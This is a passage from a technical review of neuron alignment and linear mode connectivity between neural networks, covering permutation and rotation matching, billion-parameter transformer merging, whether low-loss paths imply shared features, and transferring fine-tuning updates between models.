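| A's neuron 1: (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 7 |
| A's neuron 2: (2, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 |

Pairing the two first neurons gives the highest single score, 8, but the two second neurons then score 0, for a total of 8. The opposite pairing scores 7 + 6 = 13, so the algorithm swaps B's neurons. The swap also reduces the total squared distance between the paired lists from 17 to 7. Maximising the total score always minimises this distance, because reordering the lists doesn't change the sum of their squared entries.

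Each layer's pairing can be found separately. The rule W_l → P_l W_l P_(l−1)ᵀ then applies the permutations to all of B's weights, and it would transform a parameter-space direction in the same way.

### Matching neurons by their weights

Weight matching needs no data. It pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights by maximising the total

Σ_l ⟨W_l^A, P_l W_l^B P_(l−1)ᵀ⟩,

where the angle brackets mean the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

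The matching of each layer now depends on the matching of the others. Suppose a neuron in A's second hidden layer has incoming weights (5, 1). Its true counterpart in B has weights (1, 5), because the two neurons below it are in the opposite order. The dot product of their weights gives a score of 10, while an unrelated neuron in B with weights (3, 2) scores 17 and looks like the better match. Once the layer below is in the right order, the counterpart's weights become (5, 1) and score 26, while the unrelated neuron's become (2, 3) and score 13.

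Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best set of permutations is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. They use an approximation:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of all the others fixed. Score each possible pair by adding the dot product of the incoming weights to the dot product of the outgoing weights.
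3. Solve the resulting assignment problem and reorder the layer accordingly.
4. Go through the other layers in random order in the same way, and repeat until nothing changes.

The procedure always stops, usually within seconds or a few minutes, but it may not find the best pairing. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, weight matching failed on networks trained for fewer than about 80 epochs (passes through the data), because it relies on large weights that appear late in training. Activation matching was generally more robust.

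Neither method uses the barrier to choose a permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried a third method, which searches for the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It produced slightly lower barriers than the other two but needed far more computation.

### Barriers in convolutional networks

All three methods removed the barrier between small networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found clear barriers between ResNet-20 networks of standard width after weight matching, but the barriers shrank to zero as the networks got wider. They say this was the first time anyone had connected two independently trained ResNets without a barrier. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%, and they suspect that wider networks would do better there too.

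Ainsworth and colleagues leave open two explanations for the barriers that remain in narrow networks. The algorithms may be missing good permutations, or the networks may differ in ways that no permutation can repair. There are far too many permutations to check, so failing to find a good one does not prove that none exists. Sharma and colleagues likewise decline to count an unsuccessful search as evidence against connectivity. Even with a good permutation, the barrier can stay high in networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages recorded during training. These networks work after interpolation only if the averages are recomputed.

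An alignment computed from one pair of networks can also work for others. Sharma and colleagues trained two copies of VGG-16, another convolutional network, from different starting weights. Without alignment, the error barrier between the finished networks, A and B, was about 70 percentage points. They computed one permutation from the finished networks and applied it to B's saved weights from every stage of training. This reduced the barrier to A's weights from the same stage to between 3 and 8 points. The permutation also worked for other networks that branched off from A and B after about the fifth epoch, although they weren't used to compute it. A direction's entries would therefore need the same renumbering whether the direction came from early or late in training.

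The same team also transferred a pruning mask, a list of which weights to keep, from A to B. They made the mask by repeatedly removing the smallest 20% of A's weights and retraining the rest. They then applied it to the reordered B, reset B's remaining weights to earlier values and retrained B. B reached the accuracy of a full network even with only about 7% of its weights. Without the reordering, the mask failed at every level of pruning. This shows that the positions of A's important weights carry useful information about B once the neurons are in matching order, but not that each surviving weight has the same role in both networks, since B was retrained.

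### Transformers and wider symmetries

Permutations alone have not been enough to align transformers, whose residual stream can also be rotated. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* extends weight matching to include these rotations. It first solves exactly for the rotation that brings the two networks' residual-stream weights closest together. It then pairs attention heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates inside each head, and pairs the remaining neurons by ordinary weight matching.

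Learned matching starts from this result and adjusts the alignment by gradient descent. Each step picks a value of λ between 0.4 and 0.6, computes the interpolated network's loss on training data, and changes the rotation and permutations to reduce that loss. A never changes, and B changes only by symmetries, so each network still computes its original function.

The experiments used small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and two small language models with the GPT-2 design. The table shows the loss barriers.

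| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching eliminated the barrier for the vision models when it could rotate the residual stream, but a barrier of 0.45 remained on CIFAR-10 when it could only permute the stream. Testing only permutations would have made these networks seem further apart than they are.

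Learned matching hardly changed the permutations that weight matching had found. Nearly all of its benefit came from small corrections to the rotation. When learned matching started from the weight-matching solution, the barrier between vision models disappeared within one or two passes through the data, but without that start, some of the barrier remained after 15 passes.

### Billion-parameter models

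*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, published in June 2026, applies learned matching to much larger public models. Unlike the earlier method, its dual learned matching transforms both networks instead of only B, also learns the invertible matrices inside each attention head, and keeps the permutations from weight matching fixed. For the language models, it adjusts the transformations to reduce the loss of interpolated networks on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

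Each Pythia pair consists of two versions of the same model, one trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. The two models in the 1.8-billion-parameter pair were trained on different collections. The OLMo pair consists of OLMo-7B and its "Twin" model. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Barriers are differences in loss.

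| Pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Perplexity of the two models | Highest on the line | Lowest on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 | 45.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 0.37 | 22.3 and 24.5 | 33.8 | 16.7 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 | 13.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 | 9.7 |
| 1.8B, different data | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 | 11.7 |
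| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 | 9.8 |

For Pythia-6.9B, a barrier of 0.18 means the worst network on the line has a perplexity about 20% higher than the original models'. Without alignment, the midpoint has a perplexity of 558. For OLMo-7B, perplexity still rises more than fourfold.

The Pythia result is weaker than it looks. The perplexity of Pythia-6.9B falls from about 13 to 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line, lower than at either end. This is probably because the search used WikiText. The search cannot change what the original models compute, but it can tune the networks between them to similar text. The loss rises by 0.48 instead of 0.18 when measured from the lowest point on the line.

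The interpolated model is also worse than Pythia-1B at other tasks. On SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, Pythia-1B answers 83.9% of the questions correctly and the interpolated model answers 64.4%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing scores 50%, accuracy falls from 71.0% to 56.4%. The paper suggests that a larger training budget for the search might preserve more of these abilities. It doesn't report whether the two versions of each Pythia model started from the same random weights, so they may not be independently trained in the strict sense.

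In Pythia-6.9B, the search can adjust about 25 million free parameters, 8.4 million for the residual stream's rotation and nearly 17 million for the value and output matrices of the 1,024 attention heads. These equal less than 0.4% of the number of weights in the model, and the search can use them only in ways that leave both endpoints' functions unchanged. But weight matching, which ignores the loss, hardly helped at this scale. It left the barrier for Pythia-1B at 4.75, slightly higher than with no alignment. The low barriers therefore depend on fitting the alignment to the quantity being tested, and a direction transferred with such an alignment would need to be tested separately.

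The vision results are similar. For the largest vision transformer, the original models classify 85.8% and 83.0% of ImageNet images correctly. With alignment, accuracy along the line between them never falls below 69.4%, compared with a low of about 0.1% without alignment.

Nobody has explained why OLMo-7B does so much worse than Pythia-6.9B. The paper suggests training data, initialisation or the course of optimisation, but tests none of them. Different data are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the two 1.8-billion-parameter models were also trained on different datasets, and the barrier between them is about a third as high. The search for OLMo-7B also used a lower learning rate than the search for Pythia-6.9B, with the same number of steps, so it may have made less progress. Architecture may also matter, since Tran and colleagues report that connectivity between transformers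 after alignment depends strongly on how the models encode token positions.

The paper also shows that a high barrier may reflect a poor search. For Pythia-160M, transforming only one network gave a barrier of 0.27, while transforming both gave 0.18. Yet an appendix proves that the two approaches cover exactly the same alignments. For the residual stream's rotation, applying G_A to A and G_B to B is equivalent to leaving A alone and applying G_B·G_Aᵀ to B. The better alignment was therefore available to the one-sided search, but gradient descent failed to reach it.

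### Three networks at once

All the barriers so far are between pairs. They support only weak linear connectivity. Sharma and colleagues test for the strong form, in which one reordering of each network connects it to all the others, with three networks:

1. Train networks A, B and C independently.
2. Align A to C, and separately align B to C.
3. Interpolate between the aligned A and the aligned B, and measure the barrier.

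If the strong form holds and the algorithm finds the right permutations, A and B should now be connected, even though they were never compared directly. In tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the barrier between A and B fell as the networks got wider, but it remained much higher than when A and B were aligned directly. Sharma and colleagues regard the decrease as the first evidence that the strong form may hold in very wide networks, though their results do not show that it does.

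Indirect alignment can fail even when every pairwise match is the best available. Suppose each network has three neurons whose incoming weight vectors have length 1 and are spaced evenly around a circle. The table gives their angles.

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50° | 170° | 290° |
| B | 310° | 70° | 190° |
| C | 0° | 120° | 240° |

Matching A to C pairs neurons with the same number, which are 50° apart. In the best alternative matching, paired neurons would be 70° apart. Matching B to C also pairs neurons with the same number, which are also 50° apart. Matching A to B through C therefore pairs A's neuron 1 with B's neuron 1, which is 100° away. Matching A to B directly would pair A's neuron 1 with B's neuron 2, which is only 20° away.

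A consistent order exists in this example. Pairing B's neuron 2 with C's neuron 1, and shifting the others in the same way, keeps A and B close together but puts B and C 70° apart instead of 50°. An algorithm that considers only one pair at a time will never produce this order. A poor result in the three-network test may therefore come from the matching procedure, so it doesn't rule out the strong form. Wider layers should make such conflicts rarer, because each neuron is more likely to have a very close match in every other network.

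A shared dictionary of directions requires the strong form. Each entry would be a direction in common coordinates, with a label such as "reduces reliance on the background". If Q_A converts A's directions into these coordinates and Q_B does the same for B, then a direction t found in A would be stored as Q_A t and applied to B as Q_B⁻¹Q_A t. In the example, with C's neurons as the common coordinates, a direction that strengthens A's neuron 1 would be stored under C's neuron 1. Converting that entry for B would strengthen B's neuron 1, which is 100° away from the original, instead of neuron 2. Aligning each pair of networks directly avoids this error but provides no common entry, so a hundred networks would need 4,950 alignments instead of one each.

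The methods that produce the lowest barriers may be the least suitable for building such a dictionary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* cites an analysis by Ito and co-workers, who argue that weight matching carries over from one pair of networks to another better than methods that learn permutations from the loss, which can overfit to a particular pair. The transformer experiments above aligned only pairs of networks, so it remains unknown whether large transformers share a common coordinate system.

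### Networks that need no alignment

Another approach is to build networks so that each feature ends up on the same neuron in every run. A direction could then transfer between runs in its original coordinates, without alignment. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, call this property neuron identifiability and analyse when a network has it.

They study layers whose weights have the form F + D⊙W. The matrices F and D are fixed and identical in every run, W contains the trainable weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Setting an entry of D to zero, for example, prevents a neuron from learning a weight for that input. Because the neurons have different fixed parts, swapping two of them generally changes the network's function, which removes the usual permutation symmetry.

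Even this may not give the neurons fixed roles. Suppose neuron 1 can learn a weight only for input x1 and neuron 2 only for x2. If x1 and x2 are equal in all the data, either neuron can represent the same feature with the same weight, and the seed again determines which one does. If x2 is instead always a tenth of x1, both neurons can still represent the feature, but neuron 2 needs a weight ten times as large. Training tends to favour small weights, so neuron 1 should usually learn the feature. Bürgin and colleagues derive a general formula for the smallest weights with which a given neuron can compute a given function on the inputs it receives. Neurons have stable identities when exchanging their roles would require much larger weights overall.

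Earlier experiments with fixed weights fit this account. Some designs produced networks that could be interpolated without alignment and others did not, even though both had lost their permutation symmetry in theory. Bürgin and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because neurons with different fixed weights can remain interchangeable in practice when a layer's inputs vary in only a few independent ways.

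Their analysis assumes that separate runs learn roughly the same features and differ mainly in which neuron carries which. Fixing each neuron's role would remove the need to search for a permutation, but one network could still recognize cars by their wheels and another by their headlights.

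## Whether a low-loss line shows that two networks use the same features

Measuring the loss along a line between two networks is much easier than finding out which features they rely on, so researchers would like to use the loss to infer whether the features are the same. A high barrier might show that the networks have different mechanisms, and a low barrier might show that they share one. These claims need separate evidence because neither implies the other. Even if every pair of networks with the same mechanism had a low barrier, some pairs with different mechanisms could have one too.

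### From a barrier to different mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks trained by SGD to a low loss on the same dataset must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line connects them, even after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. By the definition given earlier, this means that one network ignores some attribute of the input that affects the other.

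To obtain networks with known differences, the team added removable cues to three image datasets. In CIFAR-10, they added a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the image's class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In the third dataset, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing from a matching class. These cues are much easier to learn than the objects in the photographs, so networks trained with cues tend to rely on them, while networks trained without cues ignore them.

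Lubana and colleagues trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks with and without cues and compared three kinds of path between them: a straight line, a straight line after activation matching, and the curve

(1−t)²θ1 + 2t(1−t)θ12 + t²θ2,

where θ1 and θ2 are the two networks' weights. They trained the third set of weights, θ12, to keep the loss low along the curve. On images with cues, where both networks do well, they easily found curved low-loss paths but no straight ones, even after permutation. The curves stayed flat only on the kind of data used to find them. When the team moved the cues at random or swapped the underlying images, accuracy changed along the path, so the networks on it did not all rely on the same features.

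This experiment tests the converse of the conjecture, because it starts with different mechanisms and finds a barrier. The team tested the conjecture more directly by fine-tuning networks trained on images with cues on images without them. At small and medium learning rates, the new weights usually stayed linearly connected to the old ones, and the network still relied on the cue. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the cue. A barrier also appeared at every learning rate if all the original training images had contained the cue. In that case, the original network had learned nothing about the objects, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism.

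Lubana and colleagues also tried to change a network's mechanism by creating a barrier. Their method fine-tunes on a small set of images without cues and adds two penalties. The barrier penalty raises the loss at random points on the line between the old and new weights, up to a fixed limit. The invariance penalty brings the network's average activations on images with and without the cue closer together. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 60% of the original training images had a cue and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without one. In the last column, the cue still indicates the label but the image doesn't, so high accuracy means the network follows the cue.

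| Fine-tuning | No cue | Cue present | Cue moved at random | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Both penalties | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| Invariance penalty only | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| Barrier penalty only | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |

The barrier penalty alone removed most of the reliance on the cue. In the dataset with clothing pictures, however, accuracy was 74.2% without the cue but only 40.4% with it, which suggests that the network had learned to avoid the answer the cue indicated. Creating a barrier can therefore change how a network uses a feature without making the network ignore it. The penalty also uses the line between unaligned weights, so in principle a network could satisfy it just by reordering its neurons. For this reason, the evidence that the mechanism changed comes from the accuracies rather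 than the barrier.

### What has been proved

An appendix to the paper proves a related theorem for networks that average the outputs of one layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron's output is a convex function of its weights, so it never rises above the straight line between its values at two endpoints. The average can therefore stay constant along a zero-loss line only if each neuron's output changes linearly along it. This requires each neuron to be active in both networks or inactive in both on every training input. Lubana and colleagues argue that two networks cannot meet this condition, however their neurons are ordered, if they rely on attributes of different complexity, such as one that a single threshold can separate and one that needs several thresholds.

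The theorem therefore shows that different mechanisms imply a barrier, which is the converse of the conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms. Proving the conjecture in this setting would require showing that networks with the same mechanism always match after their neurons are reordered. The appendix supports this only with an experiment, in which reordering the neurons connected two networks with 512 hidden neurons that had learned the same complex attribute from different seeds.

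Later papers cite the work for both claims. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) credits it with verifying that mechanistically dissimilar networks cannot be linearly connected. A 2025 paper on mode connectivity by Zhao and colleagues credits it with showing that a lack of linear connectivity indicates that the networks rely on different attributes.

The conjecture would be false if it were not restricted to networks that SGD finds. *Git Re-Basin* gives a hand-built pair of networks that compute the same output for every input in the square of possible inputs. The two networks therefore share all their invariances there, but no permutation removes the barrier between them.

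The test also depends on accounting for every relevant symmetry. Zhao and colleagues derive examples in which the barrier between two minima has no upper limit. In the network a·b·x, the rescaled solutions (k, 1/k) and (1/k, k) compute the same function, but the barrier between them also grows without limit as k increases. The barrier between the vision transformers in the previous section disappeared only once the alignment could rotate the residual stream, which contradicts Lubana and colleagues' argument that symmetries other than permutations are unlikely to matter for networks trained with SGD. Someone who had tested only permutations could have wrongly concluded that the transformers used different features.

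A loss barrier between independently trained networks is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms, because a search can fail to find an alignment that exists. A barrier is stronger evidence when the networks start from the same pretrained weights, because most of their coordinates are already aligned.

### Fine-tuned language models that form groups

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared copies of BERT fine-tuned from a single checkpoint, so the copies were not independently trained. The copies differed in the order of the training data and, in two of the three tasks, in the starting weights of the final classifier. There were 100 copies for MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), 100 for QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) and 48 for CoLA (whether a sentence is acceptable English).

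For each pair of copies, the team measured the "convexity gap", which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between them. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.6, 1.0, 0.6 and 1.0. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the endpoints, but the convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises from 0.6 to 1.0 between the two low points. A clustering algorithm then used these gaps to divide the copies for each task into two groups.

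To compare the groups' behaviour, the team used test sets on which common shortcuts fail. HANS contains sentence pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", which share their main words but differ in meaning. PAWS-QQP contains questions with rearranged words, and the second CoLA test uses sentences from linguistics papers not used for the training data. The table shows each group's mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets. F1 combines precision and recall, and the CoLA scores are correlations between predicted and correct labels.

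| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| HANS word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA, familiar sources | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 |
| CoLA, new sources | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 |

The smaller group of MNLI models, which had 12 copies, was nearly as accurate as the larger group on MNLI but scored only about a third as well on one part of HANS. The correct answer to every question in that part is that the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that judges only by shared words gets them all wrong. The larger group scored 30%, so it still relied heavily on this shortcut. The smaller group did better on another part of HANS, where the shortcut is to accept the second sentence whenever it forms a grammatical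 unit of the first. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treats sentences largely as unordered sets of words, while the larger group uses syntax, including a misleading syntactic shortcut.

The other tasks provide weaker evidence. The QQP groups differed by only 0.012 on PAWS-QQP, and ordinary QQP questions separated them more clearly. Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference in how the groups generalise. For CoLA, the smaller group contained only one copy.

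They also tried to match neurons between copies using the methods from *Git Re-Basin* and found that the neurons were already in matching order, so differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the barriers. Training longer did not generally remove the differences between copies. In QQP, copies near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it.

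However, fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size between them and didn't form clear groups. So a barrier of a given size doesn't always separate two recognisable strategies. The plain distance between two sets of BERT weights also predicted behaviour on HANS well, so the barriers may reflect how far apart fine-tuning had moved the copies.

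### A flat line between different features

Two networks can be joined by a low-loss line and still use different features. In the earlier two-feature problem, where x1 always equals x2 in training, the training loss is zero all along the line from A = (1, 0) to B = (0, 1), but A uses only x1 and B uses only x2.

Adding a ReLU to the output doesn't help. If the target is ReLU(x1), every network on the line still gives the right answer on the training data. The same could happen inside an image classifier. Suppose a neuron in A responds to wheels, a neuron in B to headlights, and every training image of a car shows both. Activation matching would pair the two neurons because they respond to the same images, and the averaged neuron could respond to a mixture of wheels and headlights. The averaged network would still recognise the cars.

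Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models, where any two solutions can be interpolated whatever features they use, but they consider it mainly theoretical. They argue that networks relying on different features of equal complexity might be linearly connected but should seldom arise, because SGD favours solutions that use all such features. The two-feature problem supports this argument only when the initial weights are small enough for every run to end near (½, ½). Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory conflicts with the argument, because networks in that theory learn only some of several equally easy features. Neither paper tests whether low-loss lines connect such networks after alignment.

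*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes experiments first published with co-workers in 2022. Yunis and co-workers branched many copies from a single training run and took random weighted averages of all the copies' final weights. If the copies had separated late enough, nearly every average had a lower training loss than the copies themselves, so the low-loss region extends well beyond the lines between pairs. For LeNet, a small image classifier, more than 300 copies showed no sign of lying in a space with fewer dimensions than their number allows.

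According to the abstract, all the copies in such a region share only a small number of correct predictions, even when each copy is accurate. How strongly this suggests different mechanisms depends on how the team counted. They counted the training images that every copy classified correctly and compared the total with the copies' average accuracy. This count tends to fall as the number of copies grows. If ten networks were each 90% accurate and made independent errors, all ten would be right on only 35% of the images, while any two would both be right on 81%.

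The thesis also reports that copies from different low-loss regions agree even less. That count includes only images that every copy in every region classifies correctly, so it cannot exceed the count for one region. Comparing pairs of copies, within and across regions, would avoid both problems.

The count also depends on how well the networks fit the training data. If every copy classifies all the training images correctly, they share all their correct predictions, whatever features they use. The thesis accordingly finds a gap only for networks that do not fit the data perfectly. In those cases, the result shows that linearly connected networks can compute different functions, but not that they use different features. Two networks could use the same features with slightly different strengths and still give different answers on borderline images. The copies also shared the early part of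 their training, so the result provides little evidence about independently trained networks.

A later experiment in the thesis compared networks' weight matrices. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each of which detects one input direction and writes to one output direction. The strongest parts were similar in copies with a low barrier between them, but not in networks with different early training, even if the later data order was the same. However, the loss can be flat along the line without this similarity. In the two-feature problem, A's only part detects x1 and B's detects x2, and the barrier between A and B is still zero.

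### Whether activations along the line settle the matter

A low loss at the midpoint says nothing about what happens inside the averaged network. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared activations layer by layer. They found a property called layerwise linear feature connectivity, in which averaging two networks' weights has almost the same effect on activations as averaging the activations themselves. If f_l(θ) is the list of activations in layer l of a network with weights θ, then

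f_l(αθA + (1−α)θB) ≈ αf_l(θA) + (1−α)f_l(θB)

for every α between 0 and 1, apart from a scaling factor that is usually close to 1.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on image classifiers up to the size of ResNet-50, using pairs that branched from one training run and independently trained pairs aligned by permutation. The property held in nearly all layers whenever a low-loss line connected the two networks. It did not hold for independently trained networks that had not been aligned.

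They proved that two conditions are enough to produce it in ReLU networks. The first, weak additivity, is that applying ReLU to a weighted average of a neuron's inputs in the two networks gives the same result as applying ReLU to each input and then averaging. With equal weights, inputs of 2 and 4 give 3 in either order. For 2 and −4, averaging first gives ReLU(−1) = 0, but applying ReLU first gives (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The condition holds when a neuron is active in both networks or inactive in both, as in Lubana and colleagues' theorem.

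The other condition is commutativity. If W_A and W_B are the weight matrices of a layer and H_A and H_B are the activations it receives, the condition is

W_A·H_A + W_B·H_B = W_A·H_B + W_B·H_A,

which is equivalent to (W_A − W_B)(H_A − H_B) = 0. The weights and activations may both differ, as long as the difference in weights has no effect on the difference in activations.

The two conditions work together as follows. Suppose the activations entering a layer are already the weighted average αH_A + (1−α)H_B. Multiplying them by the averaged weights gives

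α²W_A·H_A + (1−α)²W_B·H_B + α(1−α)(W_A·H_B + W_B·H_A).

Commutativity makes this equal to αW_A·H_A + (1−α)W_B·H_B, the weighted average of the two networks' own results. Adding the averaged biases keeps it a weighted average. By weak additivity, the ReLU then outputs the same weighted average of the two networks' ReLU outputs, which is the input to the next layer.

This property still doesn't show that two networks use the same features. In the two-feature problem with a ReLU, both conditions hold exactly on the training data. They also hold on the test input (1, 0), where A and B disagree completely. A's activation is 1, B's is 0 and the midpoint's is their average, ½. Zhou and colleagues also found that the two networks' activations often differ considerably. They present this as evidence that the property is not trivial, but it also means that the property does not require shared features.

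The property implies that the averaged network behaves much like an ensemble of the two originals. If each original has an error rate of at most ε, and the property holds exactly at the output, then the error rate along the line is at most 2ε, because the average of two outputs favours the right class whenever both outputs do. Zhou and colleagues also joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of the other without training anything to connect them, and the combined network worked. This is good evidence that the two networks' coordinates match, but one network could still detect cars by their wheels and the other by their headlights, if both store "car" in the same place.

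### Testing the line where the features disagree

A better test measures the loss on inputs where the candidate features disagree. Lubana and colleagues define mechanistic connectivity in this way: a path must avoid barriers on altered versions of the dataset as well as on the original, with each version changing one attribute of the input. For independently trained networks, the test has four steps:

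1. List the features that the networks might be using, and create test sets that randomise one feature at a time while keeping the correct labels.
2. Align the networks without using these test sets, and then keep the alignment fixed.
3. Measure the loss of both networks and of the networks between them on every test set.
4. Compare the two endpoints before looking at the path.

Comparing the endpoints is essential because the usual barrier formula can hide the difference the test is meant to find. The table shows this for the two-feature problem, using the squared error on the input (1, 0), where the right answer is 1.

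| Weights | Training loss | Loss on (1, 0) | Interpolated loss of the endpoints on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (¾, ¼) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (¼, ¾) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The loss rises from 0 to 1 along the line, which shows that the endpoints rely on different features. But the loss never exceeds the value interpolated between the endpoint losses, so the barrier is zero even on this input. Reporting only the barrier would therefore hide the difference.

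Juneja and colleagues' results show the same problem in language models. On the straight line between copies from different MNLI groups, the loss peaked on MNLI but not on HANS. They also found curved paths between the groups along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant while the HANS loss peaked. Whether a barrier appears depends on both the path and the test data, so the barrier height along one path on one dataset is a poor summary of how two networks differ.

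If two networks have different losses on a test set that randomises a feature, they rely on that feature to different degrees, whether or not there is a loss barrier between them. If their losses are similar on every test set and the loss stays flat along the line between them, they probably rely on the tested features to a similar degree. They might still differ in untested features or in how they combine the same ones. If their losses are similar but the loss rises along the line, the networks may be poorly aligned or may combine the features in different ways.

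Most of the direct evidence in this section comes from experiments published in 2022 and 2023 on models that are small by current standards. Lubana and colleagues used VGG-13 and ResNet-18 on small images, and Juneja and colleagues used a 12-layer version of BERT. Yunis's thesis dates from September 2026, but its counts of shared predictions come from the 2022 experiments on small networks. The previous section describes more recent alignments of billion-parameter language models, but their low barriers were measured on Wikipedia text, which does not separate one candidate feature from another, so they leave open whether the models rely on the same features.

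## Moving a fine-tuning update into a different network

Loss barriers give evidence about two networks as a whole. Researchers test whether a particular direction transfers by fine-tuning network A on a task, adding the resulting weight change to network B, and measuring how well B then performs the task.

Fine-tuning changes A's weights by τ_A, which is called A's task vector. Adding it to B gives the weights θ_B + α·τ_A, where the experimenter chooses the scale α. Ilharco and co-workers introduced task vectors for editing models that share a pretrained starting point. The experiments below are harder because A and B were pretrained separately.

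Most of these experiments use CLIP, a type of model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors for the class names, so it can attempt a new task without training on it. B's accuracy before any change, called its zero-shot accuracy, is the starting point, and its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning is the target. In the most common set-up, both models are ViT-B/16 vision transformers, but A learned from the DataComp-XL image collection and B from LAION-2B. Differences between them may therefore come from the data as well as the seed.

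### Addition without alignment

Literal transfer means adding A's task vector to B unchanged, and it fails. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, this raised B's average accuracy on five image tasks only from 54.5% to 54.8%, while fine-tuning B directly gave 94.7%. For a pair of T5 language models, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.1%, while direct fine-tuning gave 89.4%.

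*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports more harm from the update than these figures suggest. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 54.2% over eight image tasks, using models with the same design and pretraining data. On photographs of house numbers, it fell from 50.1% to 20.3%. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the scale of the update. Son and colleagues appear to have added the whole update, whereas the earlier experiments chose α using validation data. A small α leaves B almost unchanged, so a score close to the zero-shot accuracy is not evidence that the full update would be harmless.

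### Matching gradients along a training path

Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, looked for a reordering of neurons that would make A's update work in B. The method matches gradients instead of weights, because an update is a sum of gradient steps:

1. Divide the straight line from A's initial weights to its final weights into a few dozen steps.
2. At each step, compute the gradient of the loss in A and in the partly updated B, using labelled training examples.
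3. Find the reordering that best matches all the gradients computed so far.
4. Apply this reordering to A's path, add the result to B's initial weights, and continue.

Chijiwa proved that for two wide enough two-layer ReLU networks with random weights, some reordering of the neurons brings their average gradients as close together as desired. In modern architectures, the similarity between two training paths was weak or disappeared after a few hundred iterations.

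When both networks started from random weights, even unaligned addition gave B a useful level of accuracy. This is less surprising than it sounds. The sum can be rearranged as

θ_B + (θ_A^final − θ_A) = θ_A^final + (θ_B − θ_A).

The right-hand side is A's trained network plus the difference between two sets of random numbers. If training moved the weights far enough, the sum is mostly A, so its accuracy is little evidence about B.

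When both networks had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, adding the update without alignment always failed. With matched gradients, accuracy on new tasks such as recognising car models or birds rose well above that baseline, then fell as more of the update was added. B learned the task faster when training started from the peak than when it started from B's own pretrained weights.

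In another experiment, A had been trained on only a tenth of ImageNet and B on all of it. Moving A's update into B produced networks that shared B's better generalisation, which suggests that the update relied partly on features B already had.

### Keeping the entries that suit the target

Gradient-sign masking, published in October 2025, does not try to match neurons. It leaves A's update in its original coordinates and deletes the entries that seem unhelpful in B:

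1. Compute B's gradient on each of a few labelled examples, without changing its weights.
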